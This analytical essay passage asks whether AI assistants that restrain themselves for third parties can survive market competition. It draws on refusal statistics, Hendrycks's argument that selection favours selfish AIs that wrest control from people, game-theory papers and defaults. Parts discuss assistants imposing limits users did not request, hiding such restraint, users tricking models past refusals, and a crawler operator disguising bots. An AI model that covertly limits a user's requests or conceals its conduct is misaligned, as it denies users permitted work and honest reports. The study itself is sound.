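The effect on a developer's whole business could still be small if refusals are rare. In a general sample of 14,848 conversations with GPT-4o, the model refused a risky opening request in 540, or 3.6%. Each refusal lowered the chance of another message by 7.6 percentage points, which reduces the share of all conversations that continue by about 0.3 points. A restraint that affected one request in three would have a much larger effect, even if users minded each instance no more.

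The effect of refusals also depends on who the users are. The same version of GPT-4o lost only 2.9 points per refusal in a sample that Kireyev had selected for risky requests. With GPT-3.5-turbo, refusals may even have led people to send more messages, though the estimated rise of 8.2 points was so uncertain that the true effect could have been a fall. In that group, 78% of the users who replied to a refusal repeated their request or tried to trick the model into granting it.

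A user who keeps writing is therefore not necessarily satisfied, and Kireyev makes clear that one who stops hasn't necessarily left for a rival. He measured whether people sent another message in the same conversation, not whether they closed their accounts or came back the next day. His records come from two free research sites whose visitors were often enthusiasts and testers, and the newest model in them dates from April 2025.

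Kireyev cites one result that comes closer to measuring lost customers. Li and colleagues (2020) studied a bank's chatbot and found that about 45% of long-term abandonments came after the chatbot failed to make progress just once. The figure counts only people who left, not those who met the same failure and stayed, so a developer can't use it to estimate how likely a refusal is to drive a customer away.

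### When users don't see the restraint

When an assistant refuses a request, users can see that it chose not to do something it could have done. They often can't see this when it holds back for others' sake, such as by suggesting a slower road or sending only one booking request. Research on refusals therefore probably overstates how many users a developer would lose over such restraint.

The refusal results apply more directly to a cap on job applications. A job seeker who asks for 500 and gets 12 has received something like a refusal with reasons, or a flat refusal if the assistant doesn't explain itself. The results also apply when Claude tells a user that a publisher doesn't allow it to open an article, though the user might then blame the publisher instead of Claude. Zheng and colleagues' chatbots weren't refusing at a third party's request, so the ratings don't show whether people are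 more forgiving when an assistant does.

The success of vague answers gives a developer another commercial reason to conceal restraint. But concealment also keeps the developer from attracting customers like those who paid extra in Bartling and colleagues' market, because people can't choose an assistant for a restraint they don't know about. A developer that wants those customers has to disclose the restraint to everyone, including the job seeker who will then pay $20 for a service that sends all 500.

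## Does competition remove restrained assistants over time?

A developer whose assistant loses a few users a year because it holds back can carry on for a while. If the losses continue, the assistant may keep losing users until only unrestrained ones remain on the market, or its developer may drop the restraint first. Arguments from evolutionary biology and from economics lead to different conclusions about whether this will happen.

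### The argument from natural selection

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, an AI researcher at the Center for AI Safety, argues that competition will remove restrained assistants over time. His premises are that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. He concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, meaning that they spread at others' expense, whether or not they intend to.

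He mainly worries that such agents will take control away from people. But his reasoning also applies to an assistant that sends fifty ticket requests, because he expects that even if some developers build altruistic AIs, others will build less altruistic ones that outcompete them.

To support the first premise, Hendrycks uses three conditions for natural selection that the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out:

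1. Variation: individuals differ. Companies adapt AI agents to their own purposes and set different limits. One might tell its agent not to break the law, and another might tell it not to get caught.
2. Retention: each generation resembles the last. Developers reuse code, data and designs, and they imitate successful rivals.
3. Differential fitness: some variants spread faster than others. People adopt the agents that seem most useful to them.

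None of the conditions involves genes, so Hendrycks also applies them to products, such as web browsers. Chrome attracted users with features such as tabs and pop-up blockers, and Microsoft eventually replaced Internet Explorer with Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as Chrome.

For the second premise, Hendrycks argues that agents with weaker limits have more options. An agent able to break the law may rarely do so, but it will do better than a law-abiding one whenever breaking the law benefits it and nobody notices. He adds that a population of altruists is unstable. Restraint was unstable for Ana and Ben in the same way, since each did better by flooding employers with applications whatever the other did.

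Hendrycks considers why animals cooperate. Some return favours or protect a reputation, and others help relatives or their own group. He expects these mechanisms to make AIs cooperate with one another and leave people out, because people will have little to offer far more capable machines. That may be true of such machines, but today's assistants depend on people who pay for them and on websites that admit them, so a good reputation could still help a considerate assistant.

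### How strong is the selection?

The first premise is the weakest because Lewontin's conditions establish that selection takes place, but not that it is strong enough to matter. Hendrycks accepts that its strength is an open question, but he expects selection to be intense if AIs adapt quickly, if there are many varied AIs, or if economic or international competition is fierce.

How strongly competition selects against a restrained assistant can decide the outcome. Suppose a restrained assistant and its rival start with the same number of users, and the rival's number stays constant. If the restrained assistant loses 4% of its users each year, it still has about 40% of their combined users after ten years. If it loses 20% a year, it has less than 10%. Most developers would be alarmed only by the second case, although competition selects against restraint in both.

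Selection also acts only on differences that affect what people adopt. TCP met all three conditions for selection, since its versions varied, engineers copied them between systems, and some spread further than others. Yet its slow-down rule outlasted the browsers' connection limit, which users could notice.

Hendrycks argues from the history of AI that competition already erodes safety. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero, which taught itself chess by playing against itself, was stronger and harder to understand. Language models then acquired abilities that their makers hadn't predicted. These examples show developers accepting less transparency to get better performance. They provide little evidence about whether developers will stop protecting people who don't use their products. Waymo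 and the browser makers are closer precedents for that question.

Competition can also benefit users, which Hendrycks's account can obscure. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) studies AI providers that each want to steer users towards choices the provider prefers, as a drug company's medical assistant might steer doctors towards its own drugs. The paper proves that if the providers' interests relate to the users' in a suitable way, and each provider can tailor its assistant to each user, competition gives every user results close to those of an assistant that shares the user's goals. However, each user's payoff in the model depends only on her own action and the facts of her situation, so the model leaves out the harm that fifty requests do to other fans. Such competition could therefore produce assistants that serve their own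 users well and still clog the ticket site.

### When does competition erode a firm's ethics?

Economists have asked the same question about ordinary firms. Andrei Shleifer's *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* (2004) argues that when unethical practices such as child labour and corruption cut costs, they also push down prices and business owners' incomes, leaving the owners less to spend on ethical conduct. Shleifer nevertheless thought that competition might improve conduct in the long run, because it makes societies richer, and people are willing to pay more for ethical behaviour as their incomes rise.

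Dewatripont and Tirole (2024), in *The Morality of Markets*, reach a more surprising result: under certain conditions, the intensity of competition makes no difference to how ethically a firm behaves. In their model, a firm chooses its price and also a level of ethical conduct, *a*. It cares about profit and, to some degree, about the effect of its product on society. It settles on the level at which

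α*W*′(*a*) = *c*′(*a*) + φ′(*a*)

Here *W*′ is the benefit to society, per unit sold, of slightly more ethical conduct, and α is how much the firm cares about that benefit. On the other side, *c*′ is the extra cost of producing each unit, and φ′ is customers' added dislike of the product, measured in money. If customers like ethical conduct, φ′ is negative. The equation does not depend on how many rivals the firm has or how readily its customers leave.

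Fiercer competition has two effects on a company's temptation to cut ethical corners, and they cancel out. Customers leave more readily, so the company has more reason to cut corners to please them. But prices also fall, so each customer brings in less profit and the temptation weakens.

Suppose an assistant costs $10 a month per user to run, and a limit on job applications makes it worth $2 less to each user. Its developer values the limit at $3 per user because it cares about the flood of applications. If rivals charge $20, the developer can keep its users by charging $18, giving up $2 for something it values at $3. If competition pushes rivals' price down to $14, the developer can charge $12 and still give up only $2 for the limit.

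The bargain fails when rivals charge $11, because the developer would have to charge $9, less than the assistant costs to run, and few companies can do that for long. Dewatripont and Tirole similarly conclude that intense competition doesn't change the conduct of firms that stay profitable, but can force the most ethical firms, and non-profits, down to the standard of the least ethical profit-making firm. Even that firm may have some ethical standards, since its workers, investors or customers may care about them. A restrained developer is therefore in most danger when margins are thin and it cares much more about the common good than its rivals do.

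### Fixed prices and free assistants

The result also depends on firms being able to adjust their prices. A developer that offers a free assistant can't compensate users for its restraint by charging less. Dewatripont and Tirole mention apps as a market where outsiders often set the price. When prices are fixed, the effect of competition depends on what customers want. More competition makes firms behave worse if customers prefer the less ethical product, as a job seeker who wants 500 applications does, and better if customers reward ethical conduct.

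In one of their examples, two firms sell identical products at a fixed price to customers who prefer the less ethical version. Suppose two AI developers each have half the users, and each user brings in $10 a month in profit. If both hold back and then one stops, it wins the other's users too, which adds $5 a month in profit for every user in the whole market. Mutual restraint is stable if each developer values the restraint it would destroy by stopping at more than $5 a month per user.

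In this example, it is always stable for neither company to hold back. If the rival is already unrestrained, a developer that holds back alone loses all its users to the rival, and society gains nothing because those users get the unrestrained service anyway. The excuse "If I don't do it, someone else will" is then true. The same two companies could end up both holding back or both unrestrained, depending on what each expects of the other.

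The benefit of restraint in this theory is also proportional to the amount sold. That fits carbon emissions, since Dewatripont and Tirole count two tonnes as twice as harmful as one, but it doesn't fit a ticket site that can answer 2,000 requests a minute, where extra requests harm nobody until the total passes that number. Where leakage is complete, a developer that cares only about results has no reason to hold back, however profitable it is.

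Their result also requires customers to see how each firm behaves. Baland and Ferroni (2026), in *Do market forces erode moral actions?*, instead assume that customers know only an industry's average conduct. They cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which one company's misconduct tarnished its competitors too. With *n* firms, a change in one firm's conduct changes the average by only 1/*n* as much, so the term φ′(*a*) in the equation becomes φ′/*n*.

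For example, suppose users would pay $5 a month more if every assistant respected publishers' wishes, but they can't tell which assistants do. If one of five developers starts respecting those wishes, users will pay $1 more for any assistant, including its rivals'. As the number of developers grows, this reward shrinks towards zero. Each developer then holds back only as much as its own concern for others motivates it to.

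Baland and Ferroni also show that the effect reverses when customers dislike ethical conduct. Each firm then receives only a fraction of the blame for behaving well, so more competition leads to better behaviour. Restraint that users can't trace to a particular assistant therefore has little effect on its developer's earnings. But users can immediately trace a cap on job applications to the assistant that imposes it, so its developer can lose business as a result.

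### A moral AI that erodes its own demand

These economic models take people's values as given. In the November preprint *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, Ao and Wu (2026) ask what happens if the success or failure of an assistant's users gradually changes how many people share their values.

In the model, people meet in random pairs and play a one-time prisoner's dilemma through AI agents. For example, each player might earn 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator 0.

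The population has two kinds of people, and nobody can see which kind a partner is. Selfish people care only about points. Conditional cooperators will cooperate if they expect their partner to. They get satisfaction worth 3 extra points from mutual cooperation, making it worth 6 to them, more than the 5 they would get by defecting against a cooperator. Against a defector, they would rather defect and get 1 than cooperate and get 0.

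Without AI agents, a conditional cooperator who thinks her partner will cooperate with probability *p* expects 6*p* points from cooperating and 5*p* + (1 − *p*) from defecting. Cooperating is at least as good only if *p* is at least one half. Selfish people always defect, so at least half the population must be conditional cooperators for cooperation to occur. If only 30% are, everyone defects, including the conditional cooperators, and earns 1 point.

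Now suppose each person chooses between two AIs. The moral AI can only cooperate, while the unconstrained AI can cooperate or defect. Partners see each other's choice of AI before they act. A conditional cooperator who meets a user of the moral AI knows her partner will cooperate, so she cooperates too. Let *x* be the share of conditional cooperators. The first of them to adopt the moral AI gets 6 when she meets another conditional cooperator and 0 when she meets a selfish person, so she averages 6*x*, which is more than 1 when *x* exceeds one sixth.

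The economist Robert Frank argued in 1987 that a conscience can make a person's promises believable in this way, but he recognised that selfish people may imitate the signs of having one. The moral AI is harder to imitate because a selfish person who adopts it gives up the chance to defect. In this version of the model, no selfish person adopts it.

### Working through the 30% case

With 30% conditional cooperators, the first adopter of the moral AI gets 1.8 on average instead of 1, so others follow, but not all of them. As more conditional cooperators adopt it, the remaining users of the unconstrained AI are increasingly likely to be selfish. A conditional cooperator can then do well by keeping the unconstrained AI, cooperating with users of the moral AI and defecting against everyone else. The two choices are equally good for a conditional cooperator when about 53% of conditional cooperators,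 or 16% of the whole population, use the moral AI.

| Person | AI | Average points |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperator | Moral | 0.90 |
| Conditional cooperator | Unconstrained | 1.32 |
| All conditional cooperators | Either | 1.10 |
| Selfish person | Unconstrained | 1.64 |

A selfish person earns 5 points when they meet a user of the moral AI, which happens 16% of the time, and 1 point otherwise. The moral AI's user earns 3 points from each conditional cooperator she meets and nothing from each selfish person. She ends up with 0.42 points less than the 1.32 she would have earned with the unconstrained AI. She accepts this loss because she values mutual cooperation beyond the points it earns her.

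The moral AI's commitment to cooperate helps at first. The population averages about 1.48 points, compared with the 1 point everyone would have earned without the AI, and conditional cooperators earn slightly more as a group than before. But most of the gain goes to selfish people, who exploit users of an AI that can't defect.

The harm comes later, because Ao and Wu assume that the kind of person who earns more points gradually becomes more common, a standard assumption in theories of how preferences evolve. Conditional cooperators then become less common, and demand for the moral AI falls with their numbers.

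| Conditional cooperators | Share of them using the moral AI | Share of everyone using it | Their average points | Selfish people's average points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 53% | 16% | 1.10 | 1.64 |
| 25% | 40% | 10% | 1.02 | 1.40 |
| 20% | 20% | 4% | 0.98 | 1.16 |
| 16.7% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Once conditional cooperators fall to one sixth of the population, nobody uses the moral AI, everybody defects, and both kinds of people earn 1 point, so the decline stops. Without the moral AI, everyone would have earned 1 point all along, and 30% of the population would still be conditional cooperators.

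This outcome resembles Hendrycks's, but the reason is different. He thinks constraints are a handicap because they remove options. Ao and Wu reply that a visible constraint can also change what other people do, and that this attracts users to the moral AI. In their model, the moral AI fails because it works well enough to make its users worth exploiting.

### Hidden choices, leaky constraints and refusal

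In one of three changes Ao and Wu make to the model, people only sometimes see which AI their partner uses. Commitment is then worth less, because it can't reassure a partner who doesn't see it. If people see their partner's AI half the time, conditional cooperators adopt the moral AI only when they make up more than a third of the population. At 30%, nobody adopts it and the share of conditional cooperators doesn't change, so hiding the constraint prevents both the early cooperation and the later decline.

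In another variation, the moral AI's constraint occasionally fails, for instance because a user gets around it. With these payoffs, the results hold as long as it fails less than a third of the time. Partners still trust the moral AI enough to cooperate with it, while its user sometimes gets the chance to defect. That makes the moral AI more attractive, so people keep using it for longer, which does more damage in the long run. If the constraint fails 10% of the time, adoption ends when conditional cooperators have fallen to 15.5%, compared with 16.7% if it never fails.

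The most hopeful change lets people refuse to deal with a partner after seeing which AI the partner uses. Suppose each person earns half a point if either refuses. The population can then settle into a pattern where everyone uses the moral AI and refuses anyone who doesn't. Even selfish people adopt it, because they earn 3 points with it and half a point without it. Selfish people and conditional cooperators then earn the same, so conditional cooperators stop becoming rarer.

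Other patterns remain possible, and some still favour selfish people. Suppose that 10% of the population are conditional cooperators, who all use the moral AI and refuse to deal with anyone else. Selfish people use the unconstrained AI and deal with one another. Conditional cooperators earn 3 points when they meet each other but usually meet someone they refuse, so they average 0.75, while selfish people average 0.95. The right to refuse fully protects the moral AI's users only if enough other people use it too, and the model doesn't determine which pattern a population will reach. In practice, websites and merchants would often be the ones who have to refuse an unrestrained assistant.

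### Does the model fit assistants?

The model best fits two assistants that deal with each other directly, such as one selling a used car for its owner and one buying it for somebody else. Both could gain from honesty, and either could cheat. Ao and Wu point out that the Agent2Agent technical standard already requires an agent to publish a card describing its identity, provider and capabilities. The card doesn't certify what the agent will refuse to do, so the buyer's assistant would still have to trust the seller's assistant to behave well.

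The model fits a ticket sale or a crowded road much less well. If 100,000 fans want tickets, one fan's assistant can't see how the others behave, and sending only one request doesn't persuade anybody else to do the same. The moral AI therefore loses its attraction, which is that it brings out cooperation in a partner. If partners in the model could never see each other's AI, nobody would adopt the moral AI while conditional cooperators were less than half the population. A restrained booking assistant has to rely on people who value restraint for its own sake, like some of the drivers in Enschede who took the detour to improve traffic.

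The losses also differ, because a cooperator in the model always loses when she meets a defector, while restraint on the earlier pair of roads without leakage shortened the average trip of the developer's own users. The model is therefore too pessimistic about that kind of restraint and fits the lottery for tables more closely.

### Do market shares and values change at the same speed?

Ao and Wu assume that people choose their AI quickly and that their preferences change slowly, so the moral AI's share of users at any moment reflects the current mix of people. They don't estimate how long the decline would take. With their illustrative payoffs, the moral AI's market share falls by 1.2 percentage points for each point that conditional cooperators' share of the population falls. If that share fell by one point a year, a hypothetical rate, a moral AI with 16% of users would lose them all in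 about 13 years. Its developer would release many new versions in that time, and changes in price or quality could easily hide the trend.

Real users may be slower to switch than the model assumes, because an assistant that has learned about them over several years is hard to replace. That would delay the fall in market share but could make the eventual damage worse. If some people still used the moral AI when conditional cooperators had fallen to one sixth of the population, selfish people would still earn more by exploiting those users. The decline would then continue past the point where it stops in the original model.

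People may also change their behaviour without changing their values. Someone who is cheated three times in a month may turn off an assistant's restraint long before she becomes selfish. GPT-4o behaved somewhat like this when it played alongside o1 in Li and Shirado's games.

Developers can move faster than their users. A company can remove a restraint from its assistant for all users in one update, and rivals can copy the change within weeks. OpenAI stopped promising that ChatGPT-User would follow robots.txt just by revising a page of its documentation.

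## Can restraint be designed so that users lose little?

A developer that is losing users over a restraint could change its terms instead of dropping it. The assistant could hold back only when users lose nothing by it, share the burden among users, or yield only to assistants that yield too. The developer could also let each user choose whether to have the restraint, or turn it on by default and let users turn it off.

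### Holding back only when it costs nothing

In the mildest design, when two options are equally good for the user, the assistant picks the one that is better for everyone else. Users give up nothing, so the developer has no reason to fear losing them over it.

Ties can vanish as soon as assistants act on them. On the two roads without leakage, everyone starts on the fast road and both roads take 60 minutes, so the first driver can move to the slow road without losing time. But each driver who moves makes the fast road quicker, so the next driver loses more time by moving. If the assistant treated any difference of up to a minute as a tie, it could move only one driver in 60, which would shorten the average trip by about a minute. The best possible split would shorten it by 15 minutes.

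The ticket site has a similar problem. When 1,000 fans' assistants send one request each and the site can answer 2,000, nobody gains by sending fifty, so the tie-breaker keeps everyone at one. But if 21 of the assistants send fifty each anyway, the site receives 2,029 requests and turns some away. Sending one request then gives a fan a worse chance than sending fifty, so the assistants that hold back only when their users lose nothing start sending fifty too.

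The options must also be equally good for the user. Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, consider a self-driving car that must kill either its only passenger or one pedestrian. If both lives count equally, the options are tied, and the car might favour the passenger, favour the pedestrian or choose at random. But the options are not equally good for the passenger, who dies if the car favours the pedestrian.

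### Taking turns

In the road example, half the developer's users took 6 minutes longer than everyone else. If the two halves swapped roads each day, every user would average 57 minutes and lose 3 minutes per trip. Over 220 trips a year, each user would lose 11 hours, instead of half of them losing 22 hours and the rest losing none.

Taking turns spreads the loss among users without reducing it, but every user would now benefit from the others' restraint. Two trips would take her 114 minutes, compared with 120 if nobody held back.

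The design fails if users skip their turns. A driver with two navigation apps could follow the restrained one on her fast days and a rival on her slow days, and always arrive in 54 minutes. If all the developer's users did this, the fast road would take 60 minutes again. A user's slow day could also fall on the morning of a job interview. The developer could let users swap days, but someone who drives once a month could keep swapping and never take the slow road. Taking turns wouldn't help in the restaurant lottery, because all restrained users already have the same reduced chance.

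### Yielding only to assistants that yield

Conditional restraint is meant to remove the loss altogether. Its formal basis comes from *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), in which players submit computer programs instead of choosing moves, and each program can read the other's text before it acts. One such program cooperates if the other is identical to itself and defects otherwise.

If Ana and Ben both submit this program in the job-application game, the texts match, so both assistants hold back and each person gets 6 interviews. If Ben submits anything else, Ana's assistant floods employers with applications, and Ben gets 3 interviews at best. Neither can gain by changing programs alone, so the pair is a program equilibrium, even if Ana and Ben never compete again.

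Tennenholtz extended the result to any game with a finite number of players and moves. Each player has a floor, the payoff the others can hold her to if they all act against her. Any outcome that players can reach through their own choices, and that gives everyone at least their floor, can occur in a program equilibrium.

That includes unfair outcomes. Ana's and Ben's floors are both 3, so Ana could end up always holding back while Ben floods half the time, which gives her 4 interviews on average and him 7. Mutual flooding also remains possible. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) notes that two programs that ignore each other and always play the ordinary equilibrium move are also in program equilibrium. The theory shows that cooperation can be stable but doesn't predict that developers will reach it.

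Exact matching is also fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a single comment to a program would make its twin defect, even though the comment doesn't change how the program behaves. Rival companies would never ship identical assistants anyway.

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) discusses a more forgiving program, which cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its move. When two of these meet, each simulation may start another, but the chain ends after about 20 steps on average. With three players, a simple version can start an ever-growing number of simulations. Each one runs two others unless it cooperates outright, which starts 1.9 new ones on average, so the tenth round alone would contain about 600.

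Both methods assume that a program can read or run its rival. Developers of commercial assistants generally keep their models private, and an assistant's behavior also depends on instructions that its developer can change quickly. In practice, an assistant would need a reliable way to identify its rival and evidence of how that rival behaves, perhaps from an outside auditor.

Conditional restraint works better for two cars at a junction than for a crowd, because each car can respond to the other alone, much as people in Ao and Wu's model could refuse a particular partner. In the restaurant lottery, an assistant can't respond only to the assistants that enter more than once. If the 900 restrained assistants had agreed to enter once only if everyone did, the 100 that entered ten times would have led them to do the same. The 900 users would have been back on equal terms, but the website would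 have lost all the benefit of the assistants' restraint.

The threat might still deter rivals, since the 100's own chances would have fallen from 5.3% to 1%. But conditional promises can also help people cooperate against others' interests. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* cites earlier work on sellers who all promise to match their competitors' prices. No seller can then win customers by undercutting the others, so every seller does best by charging the monopoly price. Shops' AI agents could use the same technique against shoppers.

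### Letting each user set the level

Contissa and colleagues proposed that self-driving cars have an "ethical knob" with three settings for unavoidable accidents. The altruistic setting favours other people, the egoistic one favours the passengers, and the impartial one counts everybody equally. In a finer version, the passenger gives her own life a weight between 0 and 1, and a third party's life gets the rest. The car multiplies each weight by the probability of that person's death and picks the option with the lower result.

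Suppose the passenger sets her own weight at 0.6, which leaves 0.4 for the pedestrian. Swerving has a 50% chance of killing her, which scores 0.30, and driving on has a 90% chance of killing the pedestrian, which scores 0.36. The car chooses the lower score, so it swerves. If the pedestrian's risk were 70%, driving on would score 0.28, and the car would drive on.

A navigation assistant could offer a similar setting for time. In the earlier example with a 75-minute detour, the thirty-first driver on the main road saved 5.4 minutes and delayed the others by a total of 48 minutes. She should take the detour if she values a minute of other people's time at more than about 7 seconds of her own. Users would give up only what they had agreed to, so they would have little reason to leave.

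The weakness is that users may not agree to any restraint. In an earlier paper that Contissa and colleagues discuss, Gogoll and Müller argued that letting passengers choose their own settings for self-driving cars would recreate the prisoner's dilemma, since each would have reason to choose a selfish setting. They therefore wanted one compulsory setting that minimises harm to people in traffic.

Contissa and colleagues worried that many people would refuse to ride in cars with a compulsory impartial setting, even if those cars were safer than human drivers. If manufacturers chose the settings instead, market pressure would push them towards protecting passengers. The knob also has a legal purpose, because it leaves the choice to the passenger. The law may excuse someone who harms others to save her own life, but a programmer who makes that choice in advance is in no danger and may not have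 this defence.

The dilemma remains, but Contissa and colleagues suggest two checks that could weaken it. They expect insurers to charge more for selfish settings, because those settings put third parties at greater risk. They also think the law may have to forbid extreme settings, such as one that lets a car kill a pedestrian for certain to spare its passenger a 2% risk of death. Neither check applies to a fan who sets her booking assistant to make fifty requests, since no insurer covers the other fans' lost tickets and no law forbids the requests.

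*No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* argues that cars should have no ethics settings, personal or compulsory. A booking assistant can't avoid a setting so easily, because it has to send some number of requests. Even if users can change that number, the developer has to choose the default.

### Making restraint the default

Many people never change a setting, so a developer could turn restraint on by default and let users turn it off. Users who keep the default lose as much as they would if restraint were mandatory, but anyone who objects can turn it off instead of switching to another assistant.

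Green electricity provides good evidence on whether people keep such defaults. In a randomised trial in Germany, about 7% of households chose green power when they had to opt in, while about 70% kept it when they had to opt out (Ebeling and Lotz, 2015, *Domestic uptake of green energy promoted by opt-out tariffs*). The trial covered nearly 42,000 households, and green power cost about $15 a year extra, according to Carey (2015), in *Researcher identifies strategy to guide consumers to green energy choices*.

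People can stay with a default for years. The University of Warwick's *Making green energy the default choice can help tackle climate change* describes a Swiss supplier that moved customers to a slightly more expensive renewable tariff unless they objected. The share of households on conventional power fell from 97% to 15%, and 80% of households were still on the green tariff in the last year of the data. Households didn't use more electricity after the switch to cleaner power.

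Defaults have less effect on people who have already made a choice. *The Power of Green Defaults* (Kaiser, Bernauer and colleagues, 2020) used survey data from across Germany to estimate that households were 19 percentage points more likely to buy green power where every local default tariff was green than where none was. The gap in the trial was much larger, at 63 points. Only about 28% of German consumers were on their area's default tariff, which probably explains much of the difference. The survey can't prove that the defaults caused even the 19 points, since suppliers may offer green tariffs where customers already want them.

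People will probably opt out of an assistant's default restraint more often than they opt out of green electricity. The lights work equally well on either tariff, and $15 a year is easy to overlook. Lotz warned against reading too much into a trial in which green power was so cheap. But a fan who badly wants tickets tonight knows what she might lose, and she may be able to remove the limit with one sentence to her assistant. Users are more likely to keep the default when they rarely notice the restraint, such as when an assistant follows robots.txt.

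Even if only 70% of users kept a restrained default, it would help the restaurant's website. Suppose all 1,000 people in the lottery use one assistant that enters them once by default, and 30% tell it to enter ten times. The website receives 3,700 entries. If the assistant instead entered everyone ten times unless they opted in to restraint, and 7% did, the website would receive 9,370. But in the first case, the people who keep the default have a 0.27% chance of a table, a tenth of the chance of those who opt out.

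People who stay on a default may not be those who care most about others. *Nudging the Poor and the Rich* (Ghesla, Grieder and Schubert, 2019) covers a Swiss city whose electricity company had made a fairly green tariff the default. Four years later, the researchers asked customers to choose among the same five tariffs with nothing preselected, and compared the 1,362 responses with the customers' contracts. People who knew little about the choice, found it complicated or had put it off were less likely to have opted out, and poorer and less educated households were more often in this position. Many of those households were paying more than they wanted to, and the researchers concluded that the default worked "like a hidden tax on the poor". Some customers who would have chosen a greener tariff also stayed on the default.

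### Could a developer hide the restraint?

A developer could avoid many of these difficulties by not telling users that its assistant holds back. A serious argument for this is that TCP slowed people's downloads for decades without their being asked, and nearly everyone benefited. If an assistant's restraint delays each user by a few seconds and prevents a traffic jam, explaining it might only drive away people who would be worse off if everyone left.

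But TCP's rule was public. If a fan's assistant secretly sends only one request, she believes that it did all it could. She can't overrule it, switch to another assistant or make the other requests herself, because she doesn't know it held back. Concealment gives every user the problem that Ghesla and colleagues found among the uninformed, and removes the opt-out that made the electricity default defensible.

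Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking a developer's motives. A company might limit its assistant to one request because fifty would overload the ticket site or because fifty would cost more to run, and users couldn't tell which. If they later discovered one hidden limit, they would have good reason to suspect others, and the developer could lose users over a restraint they might have accepted if it had been disclosed. Hidden restraint can't support conditional cooperation either, since rivals can't respond to conduct they don't know about.

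Concealment may not be necessary. Kaiser and colleagues list an experiment in which a default for ecological services had a strong effect even when people knew its purpose. In another, an American online survey, 82% of participants picked green electricity when they had to choose, slightly more than the 76% who kept a green default. Ebeling and Lotz found in follow-up experiments that the effect of their default didn't seem to depend on people being unaware of it. However, vague answers succeeded in Zheng and colleagues' study, which suggests that an assistant may still lose some users by being open.

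A developer can be honest without having its assistant tell users about every small courtesy. The assistant could send only one ticket request without mentioning the limit, as long as the developer publishes the rule where users can find it and the assistant tells the truth when a fan asks why she has no tickets.

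## Can websites and merchants make restraint pay?

When a developer publishes its assistant's limits, websites can read them too. A ticket seller would rather deal with an assistant that sends one request than one that sends fifty. If the seller served only assistants that send one request, restraint would improve a fan's chance of getting tickets.

A website, merchant or network firm that can admit, slow or refuse an assistant is a gatekeeper. Conditional restraint fails when there are many competitors because an assistant can't single out the ones that misbehave. A gatekeeper might be able to single them out, because it sees every request it receives.

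### How often would sites have to exclude an unrestrained assistant?

Suppose access to a website is worth 10 points to a user on average, and an unrestrained assistant gains its user 2 more points on each site that admits it. If every site admits both kinds of assistant, users of the restrained one get 10 points and users of the unrestrained one get 12. If sites always admit the restrained assistant but exclude the unrestrained one a sixth of the time, users of both average 10 points. If sites exclude the unrestrained assistant more often than that, users do better with the restrained one.

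But sites refuse restrained assistants too. In TollBit's sample, 26% of North American sites disallow Claude-User, and Anthropic promises that Claude-User will stay away from them. If 26% of all sites refused a restrained assistant, its users would average 7.4 points. They would then do better than the unrestrained assistant's users only if sites excluded that assistant more than 38% of the time, since at 38% its users would average 12 × 0.62, or about 7.4 points.

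| Sites that refuse the restrained assistant | Its users' average points | Exclusion of the unrestrained assistant needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | More than 17% |
| 10% | 9 | More than 25% |
| 26% | 7.4 | More than 38% |
| 50% | 5 | More than 58% |

The result depends heavily on the 2 points. In the restaurant lottery, ten entries gave a diner about ten times the chance of a table, which is like adding 90 points. To offset that advantage, restaurants would have to exclude the unrestrained assistant from more than 90% of lotteries, even if they never refused the restrained one. Users could also keep both assistants and open the restrained one only at sites that exclude the other, so the restrained assistant's developer would have only occasional customers.

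Cloudflare, whose network handles traffic for over 20% of web domains, is almost large enough to give restrained assistants the advantage on its own. If all of those sites excluded an unrestrained assistant and every other site admitted it, that assistant's users would average 9.6 points. A restrained assistant's users would do better than that if fewer than 4% of sites refused it, but not if 26% did.

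### Cloudflare's labels and categories

Cloudflare has already punished one company for its conduct. In August 2025, it accused Perplexity of disguising its crawlers and removed the company from its list of verified bots. At the time, sites that used Cloudflare's standard bot protection let verified bots in by default.

Cloudflare's "verified" label is now less useful to bot operators. In *Your site, your rules*, which announces Cloudflare's July 2026 changes, Lee and Becker write that an operator earns the label by showing that it represents itself honestly and doesn't abuse the access it gets. Sites still refuse unverified bots by default, but a verified bot now gets in only if the site's owner also allows its category.

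Owners can set rules for three categories: search crawlers (Search), training crawlers (Training), and user-triggered fetchers such as ChatGPT-User and browsers operated by an assistant such as Claude or Gemini (Agent). Since 15 September 2026, new domains on Cloudflare have by default allowed Search and refused Training and Agent on pages that show ads, though owners can change the setting. Lee and Becker reason that an ad is a sign that the owner wants a person to see the page.

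Cloudflare's Agent category takes no account of how an assistant behaves. Claude-User honours robots.txt and ChatGPT-User may not, but the default blocks both. This helps Claude's users in one respect, because an effective block also keeps the page from ChatGPT's users, whereas a robots.txt request may leave only Claude's users without it. PYMNTS's *Cloudflare Blocks AI Agents From Ad-Supported Pages* reports that Cloudflare has no opt-out directive for agents yet, only a block.

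Other parts of the scheme do depend on how a company behaves. Cloudflare wants companies to run separate crawlers for search and training, so that site owners can tell why a crawler is visiting. Under the new rules, a crawler that does both, such as Googlebot, loses access to sites that refuse training, unless the owner has opted out of the change. A company that uses separate crawlers can keep its search access.

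Cloudflare is also sorting bots by how they use the pages they read. Some store nothing, some index the page, quote from it and link back, and some summarise or reproduce it in full. A bot that reproduces pages in full can't have the verified label, and one that abuses an owner's stated preference will lose it. This is close to the reward a restrained assistant needs, because an assistant that sends readers to the newspaper could keep access that a rival loses. But a site's log doesn't show how an assistant uses a page after reading it, so Cloudflare would have to find violations another way, perhaps by testing the assistants' answers.

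### Which merchants admit agents?

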